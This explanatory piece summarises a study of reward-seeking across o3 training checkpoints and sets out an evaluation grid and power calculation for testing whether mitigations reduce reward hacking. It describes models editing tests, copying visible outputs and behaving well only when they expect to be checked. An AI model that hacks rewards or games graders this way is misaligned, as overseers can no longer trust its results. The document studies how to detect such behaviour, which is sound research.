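A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, tests the hypothesis that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause of this behaviour, because keeping track of the grader earns a high reward under almost any reward function. The researchers compared four checkpoints from a large reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. If the hypothesis is right, beliefs about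 the grader should affect the model's behaviour more at later checkpoints. Earlier work on the same run found that the model reasoned about its grader more as training went on.

If leading models do seek reward in this sense, a falling hacking rate may mean that the model has become less willing to hack, or that it has learned that graders now look for hacks and punish them. Either model would behave well on an obvious test, but only the first would behave well where it expects nobody to check. Private test items don't distinguish the two cases, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. A better check is to keep the task fixed and vary what the prompt implies about the grader. If a mitigation's effect disappears when the model believes that only the visible tests count, the mitigation has changed the model's view of graders more than its willingness to hack.

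### A small test grid

A study could support a broader claim with a few evaluations if each one changes something different. The grid below is for a coding model trained twice on problems with editable tests, once with a mitigation and once without.

| Test | What changes from training | How to detect a hack |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, tests editable | nothing else (in-distribution) | compare the files |
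| Harder problems, tests editable | difficulty | compare the files |
| Locked tests, expected outputs visible | loophole | hidden tests, and a judge that looks for copied outputs |
| Terminal tasks with a planted solution | loophole and type of work | log of file accesses |
| Chat with a user who states a wrong answer | loophole, domain and grader | answer key |
| Coding problems without a loophole | no chance to hack | none needed; hidden tests measure ability |

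The researchers would run the grid on two model families, such as Qwen and GPT-OSS, and on each model before reinforcement learning. Half of the prompts in each test would be neutral, and half would state that only the visible result counts. The researchers would report the share of training-induced hacking removed for every test rather than only an average, which could hide a complete failure on one test. If training without mitigation raised hacking by less than about 10 points on a test, they would call that test uninformative instead of counting it as a success.

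The claim would be that the mitigation reduces hacking in both families on all four OOD tests that contain a loophole, which makes eight comparisons. Because all eight must succeed, the study needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it does need more statistical power than usual. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the results were independent, all eight would succeed only 17% of the time. Raising each comparison's chance to 97.5% would raise the chance that all eight succeed to about 82%, but it would also increase the multiplier in the earlier sample-size formula from 2.8² to 3.92².

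For a drop in hacking from 40% to 20%, with 200 paired prompts per test and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the formula gives three seeds. One or two more are needed because the spread has to be estimated from so few runs, so five is a sensible number. That means 20 training runs and 24,000 test responses, not counting responses from the untrained models. The study would miss effects of a few points, and it would need many more seeds if some runs hacked heavily and others never did. If the mitigation passed only some of the tests, the researchers could still report which changes it still worked under and in which model family.
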